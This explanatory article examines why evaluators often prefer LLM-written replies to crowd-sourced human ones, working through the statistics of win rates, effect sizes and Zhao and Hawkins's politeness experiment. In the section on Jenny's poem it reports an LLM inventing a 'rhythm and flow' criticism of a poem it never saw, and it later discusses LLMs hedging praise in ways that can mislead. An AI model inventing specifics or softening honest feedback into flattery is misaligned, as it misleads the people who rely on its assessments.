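# Why evaluators prefer AI-written replies to crowd-sourced human ones, and what their preferences measure

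## What is being compared, and how is a preference measured?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. When people compare two replies to the same message, one from an LLM and one from a human, without knowing who wrote which, they often choose the LLM's. Ayers and colleagues found in 2023 that clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers in 78.6% of evaluations. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* counts this result among the more credible in its field. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found a 66% preference for the LLM's writing in short pieces of polite feedback. But in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants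 generally preferred the lines that people had written.

Many of the human replies in this research are crowd-sourced, which means they come from people whom researchers recruit online, usually for a small payment, or from members of a public forum such as Reddit. Evaluators compare or rate the replies. The meaning of a figure like 66% depends on who the evaluators are, what they know about the replies and what question they answer.

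### From a prompt to a win rate

A comparison starts with a prompt, which is any message that calls for an answer, such as a question, a draft or an account of a bad day. The researcher collects one reply to it from a person and one from an LLM. An evaluator reads the prompt and both replies, then answers a question such as which reply is better. The researcher shuffles the order of the replies because some people lean towards whatever they read first, so a fixed order would favor one source. If the evaluator cannot declare a tie, the test is a forced choice. The LLM's win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators choose its reply, and evaluators with no preference for either source would produce a win rate near 50%.

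Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used ten prompts, five about good experiences and five about bad ones. For their first two studies, they recruited ten people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to answer every prompt. They kept the replies of the five writers whom a panel most often ranked as the most compassionate. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote five replies to each prompt. For every prompt, an evaluator saw one human reply and one GPT-4 reply, drawn at random from these pools so that the result did not depend on a single unusually good or bad reply.

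Some researchers ask for a ranking instead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators four replies to a request for advice on self-discipline, two from Reddit and two from LLMs, and had them rank all four without ties. They then broke each ranking into pairs and scored each source by the share of its pairs that it won. This score differs slightly from a win rate against humans because each LLM is also compared with the other LLM. Even if the two LLMs took the top two places every time, they would average only 83%, since the first-place reply wins all three of its pairs and the second-place reply wins two.

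### Testing a win rate against chance

Suppose 200 evaluators judge one pair each and choose the LLM's reply 120 times, a win rate of 60%. If nobody had a preference, each choice would be a coin toss. The win rate over *n* tosses has a standard error (the typical distance from 50% that luck alone produces) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), which is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, for 200 tosses. The observed win rate is 10 points above 50%, or 2.8 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in 200 such experiments, so the researcher concludes that the evaluators tended to prefer the LLM's replies.

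The preference was much more lopsided in *LLUMI* (2026), which tested LLMs that revise supportive Reddit comments. Participants preferred the revised version in 355 of 424 comparisons, or 83.7%. By the same calculation, that is almost 14 standard errors from chance if the comparisons are independent.

The 200 judgments usually should not be counted as independent, because most researchers use each evaluator more than once, and a person who likes warm, tidy prose in one pair will tend to like it in the next. Suppose the judgments come from 50 evaluators who each judge four pairs. In the extreme case, where each person makes the same choice all four times, the study contains only 50 independent choices. The standard error doubles to 0.071, and the same 60% is only 1.4 standard errors from chance. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in six.

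Real evaluators fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's choices are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than different people's choices, and 1 when they are identical. With *m* judgments per person, the variance of the win rate is about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the judgments were independent. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between a human and an AI as a source of empathy, and ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 across four studies. In the first study, each participant made 20 choices and ρ was 0.08. This makes the variance about 2.5 times as large, so one person's 20 choices carried about as much information as eight independent ones.

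One common remedy is to use a single score for each evaluator. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used the share of prompts on which each person chose the AI, and tested the average share against 0.5. In one blind condition, 126 evaluators averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The excess of 0.24, divided by 0.23/√126, is between 11 and 12 standard errors, so the preference is still clear under this stricter test. The other common remedy, which Zhao and Hawkins used, is a regression that lets the preference vary by evaluator and by item.

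The allowance for items matters because each prompt, like each evaluator, can contribute several judgments. Ayers and colleagues had 585 evaluations but only 195 patient questions, with three evaluations per question. Results can also differ widely between prompts. In the role-play study, the share of participants who preferred the LLM's line ranged from 5% at one turn of the dialogue to 68% at another. Averaging by evaluator doesn't account for this variation. The test that Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran therefore supports conclusions only about how other evaluators would judge the same ten prompts. Whether the result extends to empathic replies in general depends on how typical those prompts are.

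A win rate can be many standard errors from chance and still reflect a weak preference. Over 10,000 independent comparisons, a win rate of 52% is four standard errors from 50%, but hardly anyone would notice so small a preference in practice. Even when AI replies win 66% of comparisons, the human reply still wins about one time in three.

### Choices and ratings

Evaluators can also score each reply on a scale instead of choosing between replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored how empathic they found replies to 101 Reddit posts. Human replies averaged 3.71, and replies from three LLMs averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the human replies was 0.39 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly drawn GPT-4 Turbo reply would outscore a randomly drawn human one about 61%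 of the time. A modest gap in ratings and a win rate just above 60% can therefore reflect about the same difference between two sets of replies.

Ratings record the size of a difference and allow ties, but they depend on how each person uses the scale, and some people give everything a four. A forced choice avoids that problem and detects small preferences, but it records a slight preference and a strong one as the same single win. The two methods can disagree. In their second study, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM edit both Reddit advice and LLM advice. The edited Reddit advice ranked first for "overall best", although advice originally written by an LLM tended to do better on the separate scales.

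### What the evaluator knows, and who the evaluator is

Researchers tell evaluators who or what wrote each reply in a labelled comparison, but not in a blind one. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues labelled the replies, the AI's average share of choices fell from 68% to 57% in one experiment and from 74% to 62% in another. A label can change ratings by itself. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice labelled "human" more empathic and more reliable than advice labelled "AI", though no easier or harder to understand. So a labelled comparison measures the reply and the evaluator's attitude to its source together.

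Evaluators in a blind comparison can still guess which replies are AI-written. In *When AI Gives Advice*, they wrongly marked about one in five Reddit replies as AI-generated and marked the LLM replies as AI-generated far more often, but they still preferred the LLM replies.

A preference between sources is different from a preference between replies. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to choose a human or an AI before they saw any reply, and participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet after reading the replies, they rated the AI's as more empathetic. Reported separately, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether people prefer humans or AI.

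Most evaluators in this literature are third parties, who read an exchange but are not the recipient (the person whose message the reply answers). *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of empathy in patient care, found that studies relied on stand-ins for patients, medical students and others, who mostly scored written text on a single scale. Such evaluators may not judge replies as recipients would. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared recipients' own ratings with those of outsiders using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the six qualities that recipients rated, the median kappa was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts in communication. They warn that even the 0.33 may partly reflect a shared habit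 of generous scoring.

Recipients also sometimes favour AI replies. In the last study by Wenger and colleagues, participants described situations from their own lives and later rated the replies, scoring the AI's 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. Each participant's human and AI replies answered different situations, so this was not a head-to-head test. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned recipients to five-minute live conversations with a human or an AI, regardless of which they had asked for, and told them which they were talking to. Participants rated the AI clearly above the human partner only if they had wanted an AI. When the researchers had an LLM score the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between participants who had wanted an AI and those who had not. The recipients' own preferences changed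 their ratings, and a blind test with third-party evaluators is designed to exclude that influence.

### What the question asks

In an invented example, someone writes, "A magazine turned down my first short story. Here it is. Be honest, what should I fix?" One reply reads, "The ending is rushed. Give it two more pages. The rest is good!" Another reads, "I'm sorry about the magazine, that stings after so much work. The harbour scene is lovely, and perhaps the ending could use a little more room."

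Most evaluators would presumably pick the second reply if asked which is more compassionate. They might well pick the first if asked which fits the request best, since the writer wanted honesty and a concrete fix. When the question is only which reply is better, each evaluator has to decide how much kindness and usefulness should count, and two people can give the same answer for different reasons.

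Preferences can depend on the question raters are asked. When Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked which advice was most effective overall, Reddit comments with LLM edits ranked first, but when they asked which advice would do the most good over several months, LLM advice with LLM edits ranked above them. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human scientific texts with LLM-improved versions. They favoured the LLM versions most strongly for clarity and excitement. For authenticity, the average preference was slight, but some raters clearly favoured the human texts and others strongly favoured the LLM versions. An average near 50% can therefore mean either that raters have no preference or that opposing preferences cancel out.

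### Three levels of explanation

The two replies about the short story also illustrate the levels at which a preference might be explained. The lowest level is surface features, such as length, word choice and formatting, which anyone can identify without interpreting the text. The second reply has 26 words and the first has 13. If evaluators simply like longer replies, this difference is enough to explain a preference for the second.

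Strategies, the recognisable moves in a reply, are one level up. The first reply criticises, advises and then praises in general terms. The second offers sympathy, compliments a particular scene and softens its criticism with "perhaps". An evaluator might prefer a reply because of one of these moves, however long the reply is.

Higher-order social factors are judgments about the writer, or about the relationship, that a reply conveys as a whole, such as that the writer cares, has understood, or has tact. The phrase comes from Zhao and Hawkins, who suggested such factors after finding that neither words nor strategies clearly separated the replies evaluators chose from those they rejected. The second reply suggests that its writer took in the bad news and read the story closely. A third reply might be, "They were wrong to turn it down. I read the harbour scene twice." It is exactly as long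 as the first and contains no hedge or condolence, but it still gives a strong impression of attention. The evaluator has only the words to go on, but no single word or move is necessary to create that impression.

Higher levels tend to be harder to measure. A program can count words, but identifying strategies takes a trained reader, and social judgments can only be measured by asking people for their impressions. In data from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's experience (a median kappa of 0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77), but much less on whether it communicated an understanding of that person's feelings (0.29). But agreement rose to 0.60 when the question was how far a reply would make someone feel understood, so part of the difficulty comes from the question's wording.

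To classify politeness strategies, researchers often use a distinction that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson introduced in their 1987 book on politeness. It is based on "face", the public self-image that people try to protect in conversation. People want others to approve of them, and they also want to act without interference. Positive politeness meets the wish for approval by building rapport through compliments, shared jokes or signs of interest, as in "I love what you did with the opening." Negative politeness meets the wish to act freely by avoiding imposition through hedges, apologies and indirect requests, as in "You might perhaps look at the last page again, if you have time." One sentence can do both, as when the second reply about the short story calls the harbour scene lovely and then adds "perhaps the ending could use a little more room".

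## What did the experiment on polite feedback find?

Evaluators preferred LLM feedback 66% of the time in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, which centers on Brown and Levinson's two kinds of politeness. Zhao and Hawkins collected 1,248 short pieces of feedback, half from people and half from LLMs, and had evaluators choose between them. They then looked for features that separated the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

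### The scenarios

The scenarios come from an earlier study of why people soften criticism. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) gave 202 people short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on their own work. In one story, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. A row of zero to three hearts showed what Ann really thought. The participants also read whether Ann wanted to give accurate and informative feedback, make Bob feel good, or do both. They then picked her answer from eight sentences, which combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

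When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants turned to sentences such as "It wasn't terrible". Yoon and colleagues explained this with a model in which a speaker gives every possible sentence a score:

U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation − cost

The information term is higher the more likely the listener is to guess the true number of hearts after hearing the sentence. The kindness term is the average number of hearts the listener would infer. The self-presentation term is higher the more the listener would conclude that the speaker has the goals she wants to appear to have, such as being both honest and kind. Sentence length lowers the score, and the weights ω vary with the situation. The speaker usually picks a sentence with a high score.

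For a poem with no hearts, "It was terrible" is informative but unkind, while "It was amazing" is kind but misleading. "It wasn't terrible" is only moderately informative and kind, but it lets Bob infer that Ann cares about being both. A model with terms for information, kindness and self-presentation accounted for the participants' choices at least 50,000 times better than any model that left one out. Among participants who had to be both informative and kind, the estimated weight on self-presentation was 0.54, against 0.36 for information and 0.11 for kindness.

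Zhao and Hawkins kept the 13 contexts (such as a poem, a presentation and a batch of cookies), the four ratings and the three goals. They added a "default" version that gives the speaker no goal and asks what he or she would be most likely to say. This made 208 scenarios (13 × 4 × 4).

The researchers first gave LLMs the original multiple-choice task. The larger models broadly reproduced the human pattern, including the preference for "wasn't terrible" over "was bad" when a speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about bad work. The rank correlation with human answers was 0.75 for GPT-4o, but only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike people, the models mostly gave the same answer every time, and they sometimes kept softening bad news when the goal was purely to inform.

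The eight fixed sentences cover little of what people say when they can choose their own words. In the free-text experiment that followed, only 35 of the 1,248 replies used the "wasn't terrible" construction.

### Who wrote the feedback, and who judged it

For the free-text experiment, Zhao and Hawkins recruited 156 writers in the US and UK through Prolific and paid them $15 an hour. Each writer read four of the scenarios and typed what the character would say. The experiment mixed in four filler scenarios, which were about things such as a video game rather than the listener's own work. Each writer's four main scenarios came from four different contexts and included each goal and each rating once. The writers produced 624 replies, three for every scenario.

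The other 624 replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which each answered every scenario once. Zhao and Hawkins instructed them to answer in a complete sentence and keep replies "as short and concise as possible". The researchers also tried the small Llama-3.1-8B but left it out because its replies were rambling, included made-up ratings and sometimes turned into strings of random letters.

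A separate group of 156 evaluators, also from Prolific, judged the replies. Zhao and Hawkins, in *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, an earlier account of the same experiment, describe five forced choices that each evaluator made for each of four scenarios:

- One choice was between a human reply and an LLM reply to the same scenario.
- Two choices tested sensitivity to the goal. Each paired a reply to the scenario with a reply to the same story and rating under a different goal. One pair was human and the other came from a single LLM.
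- Two choices tested sensitivity to the rating in the same way, with a reply to the same story and goal but a different number of hearts.

The 66% therefore comes from 624 direct comparisons between human and LLM replies, out of 3,120 choices in total. Bob and the other recipients were fictional, so the evaluators judged how well a sentence suited an imaginary conversation rather than feedback addressed to them.

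### How strong the preference was

The overall preference is very unlikely to be luck. If evaluators had no preference, the standard error over 624 independent choices would be 2 percentage points, so 66% is eight standard errors above 50%. Zhao and Hawkins's regression gave a similar figure of 7.63.

How strongly evaluators preferred the LLM's replies depended on the speaker's goal. They chose the LLM's reply about 72% of the time when the goal was to be informative, but only 58.3% of the time in the default version, where chance would be 50% in both cases. If each goal had an equal share of the comparisons, the other two goals must have averaged about 67%. The variation between goals was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

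When nobody told the writers what to aim for, their replies came much closer to matching the LLMs'. This default condition is the closest of the four to ordinary life, where people who ask a friend about their poem do not first say how honest the friend should be. Its result is also the weakest evidence of the four. It rests on a quarter of the comparisons, or 156, which gives a standard error of 4 points, so the 8.3-point difference from chance is only about two standard errors.

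Evaluators also noticed whether a reply fitted the scenario. When choosing between two replies from the same source, they picked the one written for the stated goal 65.9% of the time if people wrote both and 75.0% of the time if an LLM did. They picked the one written for the stated rating 70.8% of the time for human replies and 76.1% for LLM replies. The LLMs were therefore adapting their replies to how good the work was and what the speaker wanted, rather than winning with one pleasant, all-purpose sentence.

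It is less clear that the LLMs adapted to the goal better than people did. The same model wrote both replies in each LLM pair, while two different people wrote the replies in each human pair because no writer saw the same story twice. A blunt writer trying to be kind may sound harsher than a gentle writer trying to be informative, so an evaluator could prefer the "wrong" reply even if both writers had adjusted to their goals. At least some of the gap between 65.9% and 75.0% may come from these differences between writers.

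### Two replies about Jenny's poem

In one of the few examples Zhao and Hawkins print, Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Karen gives it no hearts and wants to be both informative and kind. The human reply is, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." The LLM's reply begins, "I loved the effort you put into your poem". It then mentions a lot of potential and adds that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement".

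The LLM's reply has 26 words to the human one's 12, and it seems more informative because it identifies something for Jenny to work on. But the scenario doesn't include her poem. The model had only a story of a few lines and a row of empty hearts, so it made up the trouble with the rhythm and flow. Evaluators have no poem to check this criticism against, so they can't mark the reply down for it. A real Jenny could, and if the rhythm was the only thing that worked in her poem, the advice would be harmful.

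The human writer made things up as well, since nothing in the story suggests that Jenny is talented. Neither reply conveys that Karen gave the poem the lowest possible rating. The human reply is also less tactful, because "put in more effort" implies that Jenny did not try very hard, while the LLM's reply praises her for trying. An evaluator could easily prefer the LLM's reply for its length, apparent detail, praise or tact, and a single choice does not show which of these mattered.

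The same story appears with two hearts and the informative goal. The human reply is, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." The LLM's reply says that Karen liked most of the poem but that there is "definitely room for improvement in a few places", without identifying any of them. It is five words longer (15 against 10) and sounds more like criticism from someone who has read the poem closely, but it contains hardly more information.

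These are only examples, and Zhao and Hawkins do not report how evaluators judged them. They told the LLMs to be brief to keep the two sets of replies similar in length, but they do not report average word counts, so we can't tell whether this worked. If the LLMs' replies were usually one and a half times or twice as long as the human ones, some of the 66% could reflect a preference for longer replies.

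### How the models' politeness differed from people's

The human writers used more casual words, such as "awesome" and "great", and the LLMs used more formal ones, such as "fabulous" and "excellent". The LLMs also followed more regular patterns. A classifier could correctly guess which of the four goals a reply was meant to serve for about 70% of LLM replies and about 40% of human replies. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the work was poor, the LLMs often combined a compliment with a suggestion, as in the reply about Jenny's rhythm and flow.

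Zhao and Hawkins compared replies using a list of politeness strategies drawn from Brown and Levinson's work and a later study of politeness in online requests. Besides positive and negative politeness, the list includes "off-record" strategies, which hint at the message and leave the speaker room to deny it, such as saying "It was interesting" about something with no hearts. It also includes "bald-on-record" strategies, which state the message without softening, as in "I didn't like the cookie at all". GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the polite phrases in every reply and assigned up to three strategies to each phrase. The researchers then checked all the labels by hand and corrected those they thought wrong.

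People and LLMs both relied mainly on positive and negative politeness, and used more positive politeness as the work got better. People used less hedging, a form of negative politeness, when the work was good, but LLMs kept hedging, most noticeably when the goal was to be informative and the work had earned two or three hearts.

Hedging bad news protects the listener's feelings, but hedging praise can mislead, because a listener may take the hedge as a sign of hidden doubts. Zhao and Hawkins give the example "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which could be a warning about weaknesses or just a chatbot's way of approving. They did not test whether readers misunderstand such sentences.

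Zhao and Hawkins have changed how they describe the LLMs' extra hedging. In the first version of the paper, they called it a "fundamental misalignment" with the way people communicate and suggested that training LLMs to avoid harm might be responsible. In a 2026 version, which Zhao submitted as a master's thesis, they stress that they are describing the difference, not judging it, and suggest that users may want an AI system to keep some distance. The experiment provides no direct evidence for either explanation. Evaluators still preferred the LLMs' replies, but they may have liked the hedging, ignored it, or disliked it and found enough else to like.

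### Measuring the difference between two sets of replies

Zhao and Hawkins compared the replies that evaluators chose with those they rejected to find out what the evaluators were responding to. Their main measure of the difference was the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word or strategy occurs in two collections. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when the collections have nothing in common.

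The calculation starts by averaging the two collections. If a word makes up a share *p* of one and a share *q* of the other, its average share is *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. The JSD is then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over all the words.

Suppose replies use only two words, "great" and "excellent". People use "great" 75% of the time and "excellent" 25% of the time, and LLMs do the reverse. The average share of each word is 50%. The human half of the formula contains 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), which is 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189. By symmetry the LLM half gives the same number, so the JSD, which is the average of the two, is also 0.189. If people and LLMs both used each word half the time, every ratio would be 1, so every logarithm and the JSD would be 0.

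Real collections never match exactly, even when the same person wrote both, because small samples vary by chance. Zhao and Hawkins used a permutation test to estimate the effect of chance. They shuffled the labels, which randomly assigned each reply to a group, and recalculated the JSD. The average over many shuffles is the JSD to expect when the groups do not really differ. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a JSD at least as large as the one observed.

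They also used a method that does not depend on counting. The program SBERT turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained several simple classifiers to sort replies into groups from these numbers and reported the best. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparison | Words: JSD (average when shuffled) | Strategies: JSD (average when shuffled) | Embedding classifier |
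|---|---|---|---|
| Human and LLM replies | 0.175 (0.058) | 0.023 (0.006) | 83% correct |
| Chosen and rejected replies | 0.013 (0.009) | 0.008 (0.006) | 54% correct |

Human and LLM replies differed significantly in both words and strategies, and the classifier could usually tell them apart. Chosen and rejected replies also differed significantly in their words (p < 0.001), but only slightly. Their strategies did not differ significantly (p = 0.087), and the classifier did little better than chance at telling chosen replies from rejected ones. Zhao and Hawkins took these results as a sign that preferences may be driven by higher-order social factors, beyond which words and strategies a reply uses.

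### Why chosen and rejected replies would look alike anyway

This inference is weaker than it looks, because most of the similarity between the chosen and rejected replies comes from the mix of sources in each group. In the direct comparisons, LLMs wrote 66% of the chosen replies and people wrote 34%. Those proportions were reversed among the rejected replies. Since both groups contain human and LLM replies, any difference between the two sources looks smaller when chosen replies are compared with rejected ones.

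In the two-word example, if 66% of the chosen replies come from LLMs, which use "great" 25% of the time, and 34% come from people, who use it 75% of the time, then "great" makes up 0.66 × 25% + 0.34 × 75% = 42% of the chosen words. By the same reasoning, it makes up 58% of the rejected words. The gap between people and LLMs was 50 points, but the gap between chosen and rejected replies is only 16 points, which is 0.32 times as large because 66% minus 34% is 32%.

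The JSD shrinks even more because it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when differences are modest. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10. In the example, the JSD between chosen and rejected words is 0.019, about a tenth of the 0.189 between people and LLMs.

For strategies, the JSD between human and LLM replies was 0.023. A 66% preference for LLMs, whatever the reason for it, would on its own produce a JSD of about a tenth of that, or 0.002, between chosen and rejected replies. The observed JSD between chosen and rejected replies was 0.008, which is about 0.002 above the average of 0.006 when shuffled. This result could have occurred if evaluators chose the LLMs' replies for their typical mix of strategies, or if they cared only about length, so the lack of a significant difference cannot rule strategies out.

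The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the chosen LLM replies are typical of all LLM replies, and that the chosen human replies are typical of all human ones. If evaluators strongly favoured certain strategies, they would also favour them within each source, and chosen and rejected replies would differ by more than 0.002. The result is therefore evidence against a very strong preference for particular strategies.

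The result is weaker evidence against a moderate preference. Suppose that half of all replies contain a certain compliment, and that when only one of two replies has it, evaluators pick that reply 66% of the time, a preference as strong as their overall preference for LLMs. The compliment would appear in 58% of chosen replies and 42% of rejected ones. If replies contain three polite phrases on average, it would make up 19% of the polite phrases in chosen replies and 14% in rejected ones, for a JSD of about 0.004. That is close to the smallest excess the test could have detected.

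The calculation also assumes that the comparison included only the 624 choices between a human and an LLM reply. Zhao and Hawkins do not state whether they also included the goal and rating choices, in which both replies came from the same kind of source. If they included all five kinds of choice, LLMs would have written only about 53% of the chosen replies and 47% of the rejected ones, and the difference between the sources would shrink to less than a hundredth of its size. The comparison would then be almost no help in explaining why evaluators preferred LLMs.

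The averages from shuffling indicate roughly how large the groups were, because they get smaller as the groups get larger. For strategies, the average was 0.006 both for human against LLM replies, with 624 on each side, and for chosen against rejected replies, as expected if only the direct comparisons were included. For words, the average was 0.058 for human against LLM replies but 0.009 for chosen against rejected ones, which suggests that the chosen and rejected groups were much larger. The word result also fits the calculation less well. A tenth of the excess for human against LLM replies would be about 0.012, but the excess for chosen against rejected replies was only 0.004. The small but significant difference in words between chosen and rejected replies may therefore reflect whether replies fitted the goal and rating more than who wrote them.

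The classifier's 54% accuracy is puzzling for a similar reason. In the direct comparisons, a classifier could do better without measuring the quality of the replies. LLM authorship could be detected with 83% accuracy, so always choosing the reply identified as the LLM's would be right about 61% of the time (0.83 × 0.66 + 0.17 × 0.34). If all five kinds of choice were included, this method would be right only about 52% of the time. So the classifier either learned mostly from choices within a single source or missed a pattern that the embeddings contained. In both cases, its 54% accuracy doesn't show that nothing in the text predicts what evaluators prefer.

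The classifier also had a harder task than the evaluators because it classified each reply on its own, while they compared two. "It was pretty good" might beat "It was bad" in one pair and lose to a more thoughtful reply in the next. The same sentence would then be labeled once as chosen and once as rejected, and no classifier could predict both labels from the sentence alone.

### What frequency counts leave out

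Even with far more data, comparing frequencies would miss much of what makes feedback effective, such as its length. The JSD compares proportions, so it treats two replies with the same mix of words or strategies as identical, even if one is twice as long. If evaluators chose the longer reply in most pairs, neither JSD would necessarily show it.

Counts also ignore the order of strategies and how they combine. "I loved the images, but the ending could use some work" contains the same compliment and softened criticism as "The ending could use some work, but I loved the images." Many people would hear the second as kinder because it ends with the praise. A compliment followed by specific advice may also seem sincere where the compliment alone would sound like flattery, but a count records the two strategies separately.

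It is harder still to measure whether a strategy fits the situation. Evaluators might welcome hedges in feedback on a terrible poem and dislike them in feedback on a wonderful one. Chosen replies would then contain more hedges than rejected ones at zero hearts and fewer at three. If the ratings were pooled, the two effects could cancel, and hedging would seem not to matter. Zhao and Hawkins found that the difference between people and LLMs did vary with the rating, with their use of negative politeness diverging most when the work was good. But they report the comparison of chosen and rejected replies only for all ratings and goals together.

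The labels add noise. Zhao and Hawkins report that, before correction, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned exactly the same set of strategies only 39.8% of the time. The JSD between the two models' labels for the same replies was 0.045, about twice the difference in strategy between human and LLM replies. Much of the problem came from overlooking context. For example, a model might label "there is still room for improvement" an understatement regardless of the rating, though it is one only if the work was bad. Correcting the labels by hand should have helped, but the researchers acknowledge that others could reasonably label many phrases differently. Random labelling errors tend to blur real differences, which makes a null result more likely.

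### Do higher-order social factors explain the choice?

Higher-order social factors may still matter, but Zhao and Hawkins arrived at them by elimination, and their tests could not rule out the alternatives. They suggest this explanation cautiously and list why evaluators prefer the replies they do among the questions they could not answer. A direct test would need evaluators to rate how caring, tactful or attentive each reply seemed, but Zhao and Hawkins collected only preferences.

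They also do not say which social factors they mean. One candidate is the self-presentation term in Yoon and colleagues' model of polite speech, which depends on what the listener concludes about the speaker's motives rather than about a poem. If evaluators draw similar conclusions, they might prefer the reply about rhythm and flow because its writer seems to be trying to be both honest and kind, while the writer of "Put in more effort" does not seem to have managed either. Yoon and colleagues studied what speakers say, not what readers prefer, so neither study has tested this extension of their model.

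On this account, strategies and social factors are compatible explanations of an evaluator's choice. The compliment, the specific criticism and the softening "could" lead the evaluator to infer that the writer cares, and that impression causes the choice. Any one strategy can still be only weakly linked to the choice, because many different combinations of strategies can create the same impression.

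### The simpler guess that evaluators chose what sounded nicer

Zhao and Hawkins also suggest that evaluators may have paid too little attention to the rating and the goal, even though every scenario stated both, and picked whichever reply "sounds nicer".

The strongest form of this guess, that evaluators ignored the goal and always chose the nicer reply, conflicts with the other results. Given one reply written to be kind and one written to be informative, such evaluators would pick the kind one whether the scenario asked for kindness or information. Over a balanced set of pairs, they would be right about 50% of the time. The actual evaluators chose the reply that fitted the goal 65.9% of the time for human-written pairs and 75.0% for LLM-written pairs. The same reasoning applies to the ratings.

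Evaluators could still have been inattentive much of the time. If they used the goal in half of the LLM pairs, always identified the right reply when they did, and otherwise chose without regard to it, they would also reach 75%. They were paid by the hour to read 20 similar pairs about imaginary poems and presentations, and may well have skimmed some of them.

The preference for LLM replies was strongest when the speaker's goal was to be informative, as this explanation would predict. People who are allowed to be blunt sometimes write "It was terrible", while LLMs tend to keep softening their feedback. An evaluator who has forgotten this goal would then see a rude reply next to a pleasant one. When the goal is to be kind, people write pleasantly too, so niceness gives the LLM less of an advantage.

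But an attentive evaluator could produce the same pattern. If the goal is to be informative, a reply with comments on rhythm and flow looks better than one that only calls the poem bad, and LLMs may supply such details more often. If evaluators are favoring niceness, the LLMs' advantage under the informative goal should be greatest for work with no hearts or one heart, where honest replies are the most unpleasant. If they are favoring detail, the advantage should persist for good work, where a blunt reply is also a nice one. Zhao and Hawkins give the preference for each goal but do not break it down by rating, so we can't tell from their published figures which explanation is right.

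## In which tasks do evaluators prefer the model, and in which the human?

Evaluators prefer LLMs' replies most consistently when the task is to respond to someone's troubles in a short written message. Their preference is much weaker for literary prose, and in one scripted role-play they preferred the human-written lines. Empathy is by far the most studied task, so it gives the best estimate of how strong the preference is.

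### Replies to people who want support

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed 23 studies of how people perceive empathy from AI, according to *Teaching*, an APS Observer column for psychology teachers. They also pooled 19 effect sizes, all of which favored AI, and found an overall Hedges' *g* of 0.54, as Gueorguieva and colleagues report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for small samples, so the average AI reply scored about half a standard deviation above the average human one.

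Some of the human writers in these studies had relevant training. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found the same preference when trained crisis responders wrote the human replies. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians evaluated psychological advice in Swedish without knowing who had written it, and rated the AI's advice as comparable to the experts' or better.

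### Turning an effect size into a win rate

Zhao and Hawkins reported a win rate of 66%, not a gap in ratings, so comparing their result with Ong and colleagues' takes a conversion. Suppose that ratings of human replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that ratings of AI replies follow the same curve shifted up by *g*. Draw one reply from each group and subtract the human rating from the AI rating. The difference averages *g*. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. The AI reply has the higher rating whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

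P = Φ(*g*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *g* = 0.54, *g*/√2 is 0.38 and P is 0.65. If evaluators always chose the reply they would rate higher, AI would win about 65% of the time. In the other direction, Zhao and Hawkins's 66% corresponds to a *g* of 0.58. The preference for LLMs in polite feedback is thus about as strong as the average preference in empathic replies.

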